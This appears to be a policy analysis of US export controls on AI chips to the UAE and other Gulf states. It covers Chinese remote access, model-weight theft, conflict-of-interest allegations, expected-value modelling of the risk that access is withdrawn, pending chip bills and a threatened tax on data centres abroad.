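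Approved buyers still need a licence to transfer chips to a company in the UAE that isn't on the approved list, or to send them to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, including in the Gulf. Under its January 2026 rule, officials refuse these licences by default for Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Abu Dhabi can therefore face stricter treatment than its parent in Shanghai, which can get case-by-case review for chips like the H200.

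This requirement only works if exporters know who owns their customers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises them to trace each customer's ultimate owners, because a customer's address outside China is weak evidence of who owns it. A smuggler could still pass that check by using a shell company whose real owner is well hidden.

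Approved buyers must also still comply with the end-use controls in Part 744, which cover uses such as weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In July BIS lifted only some missile-related restrictions for the UAE.

BIS has an export control officer presence in the UAE and works with the Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive goods, according to the Federal Register. There is a lot to monitor, because the UAE is one of the world's busiest trading hubs and approved buyers can import an unlimited number of chips.

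### Remote access by Chinese customers

Chinese companies don't need to smuggle chips if they can rent remote access to them. Just Security warned in July that the UAE rule had removed the limits on Chinese companies' remote access to Emirati data centres, because those limits were conditions of export licences that approved buyers no longer needed.

BIS closed much of this gap with its November 2026 control on data centres that serve large Chinese customers. By a rough calculation, a cluster at the control's threshold of about 760 H100s would take about two years to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. The threshold therefore prevents Chinese developers from training leading models in the Gulf, but they can still rent enough chips to run or adapt existing models.

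The new control depends on what the supplier knows, so a Chinese developer could get around it by renting through a front company in a third country or splitting its work among unconnected operators. The customer checks in the Qatar deal could catch a front company. The UAE rule doesn't require such checks, although large American cloud companies have their own reasons to do them.

BIS can also punish a data centre operator that has broken no export rule. Under a May 2025 policy, it may put a foreign company on the Entity List for training AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg). Companies on the list need a licence for most American technology and usually can't get one. G42 would lose far more from being listed than it could earn from any Chinese customer. Baker McKenzie (2026)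 advises data centre operators to review their obligations whenever they take on new customers, add capacity or change their services.

### Theft of model weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying for the training. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The theft is also hard to notice because the original files stay where they were.

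If OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, it has to protect its model weights there from foreign hackers, dishonest employees and possibly the host government. Stolen chips become obsolete within a few years, but stolen weights could immediately give a competitor a model that cost billions of dollars to develop.

The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS never enforced it. Officials relied instead on licence conditions for the chips. According to Just Security, the loss of US oversight under the July rule may make weights harder to protect.

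The rule may also have given the UAE government better hacking and network surveillance tools. It changed the UAE's country group, which seems to allow Emirati government bodies to receive such technology from the US under a licence exception that previously excluded them. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS did not draw attention to this. There is no evidence that the UAE has used such tools to steal a model.

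American developers that run their own data centres can make up for some of the lost oversight by encrypting model weights, restricting who enters the building and keeping their newest models in the United States. They also have more to lose from a theft than anyone else. But a developer weighs the risk to its own business, while the US government also has to consider what a hostile state could do with a stolen model.

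In November 2026 the UAE and Qatar joined a US-led declaration on the need to safeguard sensitive AI technology, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It proposes five working groups, including one on "security hubs". The declaration is much weaker than a licence condition, which BIS can enforce by stopping a shipment.

### The Emirati stake in a Trump family business

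Some critics believe the UAE got better access to chips partly because of its business ties with President Trump's family. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42. According to Just Security, he bought a half-billion-dollar stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The company reportedly agreed to the deal in January 2025, just before Trump took office.

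Both governments deny that the investment influenced chip policy. Trump has said that he did not know about the investment and that his sons handle the business. World Liberty has said that neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the deal.

The timing fits the allegation, since all the relaxations for the UAE came after the investment. But the stake did not bring quick results, as G42 then waited ten months for approval to buy about a third of the chips it wanted for a single year. Saudi Arabia's Humain was allowed to buy the same number on the same day, but this is only weak evidence against the allegation because the Trump family also has business ties there.

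Equal treatment is a weaker explanation for the July rule, which gave G42 licence-free access that no Saudi or Qatari company has. The UAE's support in the war and its investment in the United States are plausible reasons for this access, and both would have existed without the cryptocurrency deal. The public evidence establishes that there was a conflict of interest, but it does not establish that the conflict changed the decision.

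For investors, the allegation matters even if it is false. It gives President Trump's opponents a reason to investigate the UAE rule, and a future president could cite it when withdrawing the country's access.

### How to value uncertain access

A data centre needs new chips every few years, so its owner has to consider whether Washington will still allow them. The simplest way to include this doubt in an investment decision is an *expected value*, which weights each outcome by its probability:

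Expected value = p × value with continued access + (1 − p) × value after a cut-off

Here p is the probability that access continues. In the Carnegie model, a 100-megawatt data centre is worth about $10 billion in the United States and, without the war, $10.35 billion in the UAE. Suppose that a cut-off would reduce the UAE centre's value to $5 billion. The owner could keep using the chips already there, but would have to run them longer than planned and then find another use for the building. If the probability of a cut-off is 10%, the expected value is:

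0.9 × $10.35 billion + 0.1 × $5 billion ≈ $9.82 billion

The risk costs about $535 million, nearly as much as opening a year late, and puts the UAE centre $185 million below the American one. The probability at which the two are equal is the UAE's lead divided by the loss from a cut-off:

$0.35 billion ÷ $5.35 billion ≈ 6.5%

The $5 billion is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

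| Value after a cut-off | Cost of a 10% risk | Risk that cancels the UAE's lead |
|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $235 million | 15% |
| $5 billion | $535 million | 6.5% |
| $2 billion | $835 million | 4.2% |

An American hyperscaler probably belongs near the top of the table. If Microsoft lost access to new chips in Abu Dhabi, it could serve its customers from other countries and might move its newest chips back to the United States. G42 does most of its business in the UAE, so it would lose much more.

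The risk that access is withdrawn is hard to dismiss because data centres need new chips years after they open. One that opens in 2028 and replaces its chips every four years will need new ones in 2032, when President Trump will no longer be in office. Its owner has to guess what export policy a future president will adopt.

A future government might also choose a milder measure than a cut-off, such as bringing back licences for approved buyers. If a new data centre then had to wait six months for its chips, it would lose roughly $300 million. A centre that already had chips would lose less, because it could keep earning money with them while it waited for new ones.

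Companies with a suitable American site have little reason to wait for Washington's policy to become clearer. Even if the UAE were certain to have access a year from now, a $10.35 billion data centre there would be worth only $9.76 billion today if it opened a year late, which is less than the value of building in the United States immediately.

Doubt about future access can also speed up some purchases. G42's approval expires in April 2027, so the company has a reason to buy chips before then, as long as a building will soon be ready for them.

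Better security could pay for itself by making a cut-off less likely. In the example, cutting the risk from 10% to 5% would be worth about $270 million to the owner. A Gulf company might therefore benefit from counting its chips, checking its customers and letting American inspectors in, even where the UAE rule no longer requires it.

### The chip bills in the defence act

Congress is considering tighter chip controls as part of the annual defence policy bill. On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the bill, which is more than 4,000 pages long, and the House could vote on it within days, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. It includes three measures on chips:

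- **The AI Overwatch Act** would stop sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwells to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act**, as first introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and exporters to report signs of diversion.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including machines from the Dutch company ASML.

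None of these was law on 9 December. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) still had a blank space for the bill's number. Both chambers must pass the bill, and then either the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. If that doesn't happen before the new Congress meets in January, supporters will have to start again.

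The bill has a good chance of passing. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include the chip measures in the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December. Support for the measures grew after Jensen Huang testified about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

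A chip measure can still fail even with support from congressional leaders. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, backed by the White House, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The House passed an earlier version of this year's bill by only 216 votes to 212 in July, and Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version because they opposed the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

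Even if all three measures become law, they should have little direct effect on Gulf buyers. Officials already refuse to license Blackwells for China, so the AI Overwatch Act would mainly prevent President Trump from changing that. The Gulf states are unlikely to count as countries of concern, a term Washington normally uses for adversaries. But a ban could lead Chinese developers to look harder for chips abroad, which would put more pressure on security in the Gulf.

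The Chip Security Act could affect every Gulf buyer if the final text keeps the location requirement. But the requirement might also give the US government less reason to withdraw their access. If it could verify that chips were still in Abu Dhabi, it would recover some of the information it lost when it dropped the licence conditions. Location checks would not address remote access or the theft of model weights.

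The MATCH Act matters to the Gulf mainly because of its effect on Huawei. If Chinese factories can't buy better equipment, Huawei will have fewer chips to offer Gulf buyers who lose access to American ones.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026). Just Security had expected a change of control to bring more scrutiny of the Gulf chip deals. Democrats have already pressed President Trump on chip exports, but mostly about China. Senate Democrats held a news conference on the subject during his September meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

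Congress can't easily cancel the UAE rule while Trump is in office. The executive branch decides on export licences, so Congress has "limited direct power", according to an expert quoted in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026). Trump could veto a law that ended the UAE's access, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The new majority can still demand documents, question officials in public and attach conditions to bills the president needs. Investigations could make the Commerce Department slower to approve licences for Humain or Qai, even if no law changes. In mid-November, Hancock described fears in the Gulf that the turmoil at Nvidia would make Washington more reluctant to approve exports. That had not yet happened five days later, when the department announced the Qatar deal.

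The president could end the UAE's access much faster than Congress could. Squire Patton Boggs notes that the arrangement is purely administrative and that Washington can revise it at any time. BIS didn't have to seek public comment on the July rule or delay its start, and it took effect the day BIS announced it. A later rule could presumably reverse it just as quickly. If the chip bills pass, the new restrictions will be harder to undo than the UAE's privileges, because repealing them would take another law.

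The risk therefore seems fairly low until January 2029, when the next president takes office, unless somebody proves a serious security breach in the Gulf. After that, nobody can estimate it with much confidence. A Democratic president might bring back licences, but American companies would by then have billions of dollars invested in the UAE and a strong interest in keeping their access.

### The threat to tax data centres abroad

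The most immediate threat to American investment in the Gulf came from President Trump, who said on 20 November 2026 that American companies that build data centres in other countries would face a heavy tax. Three days later, his Commerce Department agreed to authorise up to 200,000 chips for data centres that American companies would operate in Qatar.

One possible explanation is that the tax was not yet a real plan. Trump gave no details and said he had not told his officials about it. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the news conference, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. The tax had no published rate, start date or legal basis, and there is no sign that it had become law or policy by 9 December.

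A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, which Democrats will control from January. The president could pressure companies more quickly by delaying export licences or threatening their government contracts. Approved American buyers in the UAE no longer need licences, so delaying them would work better against projects in Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

Trump's only example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland, where Google had announced a €13 billion investment in September. If the tax applied to every foreign country, it would make all of them less attractive relative to the United States, but it would not put the Gulf at a disadvantage to Finland or Canada.

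Even a small tax could change where companies build. In the Carnegie model, a 2% tax on revenue would cost a data centre about $350 million, enough to cancel the UAE's peacetime lead. A one in five chance of a 10% tax would have the same expected cost.

The effect would also depend on who counts as the builder. The American companies that operate Khazna's buildings in Abu Dhabi might pay nothing under a tax on construction, but they would pay a tax on foreign computing revenue. Until the White House explains which tax it means, renting from a Gulf owner looks safer for an American company than building its own data centre.

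Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. This could be true for companies that serve local customers, because a tax on their American competitors would let them charge more. But the largest Gulf campuses need American tenants, and G42 would gain little from weaker competition if OpenAI or Microsoft rented less space.
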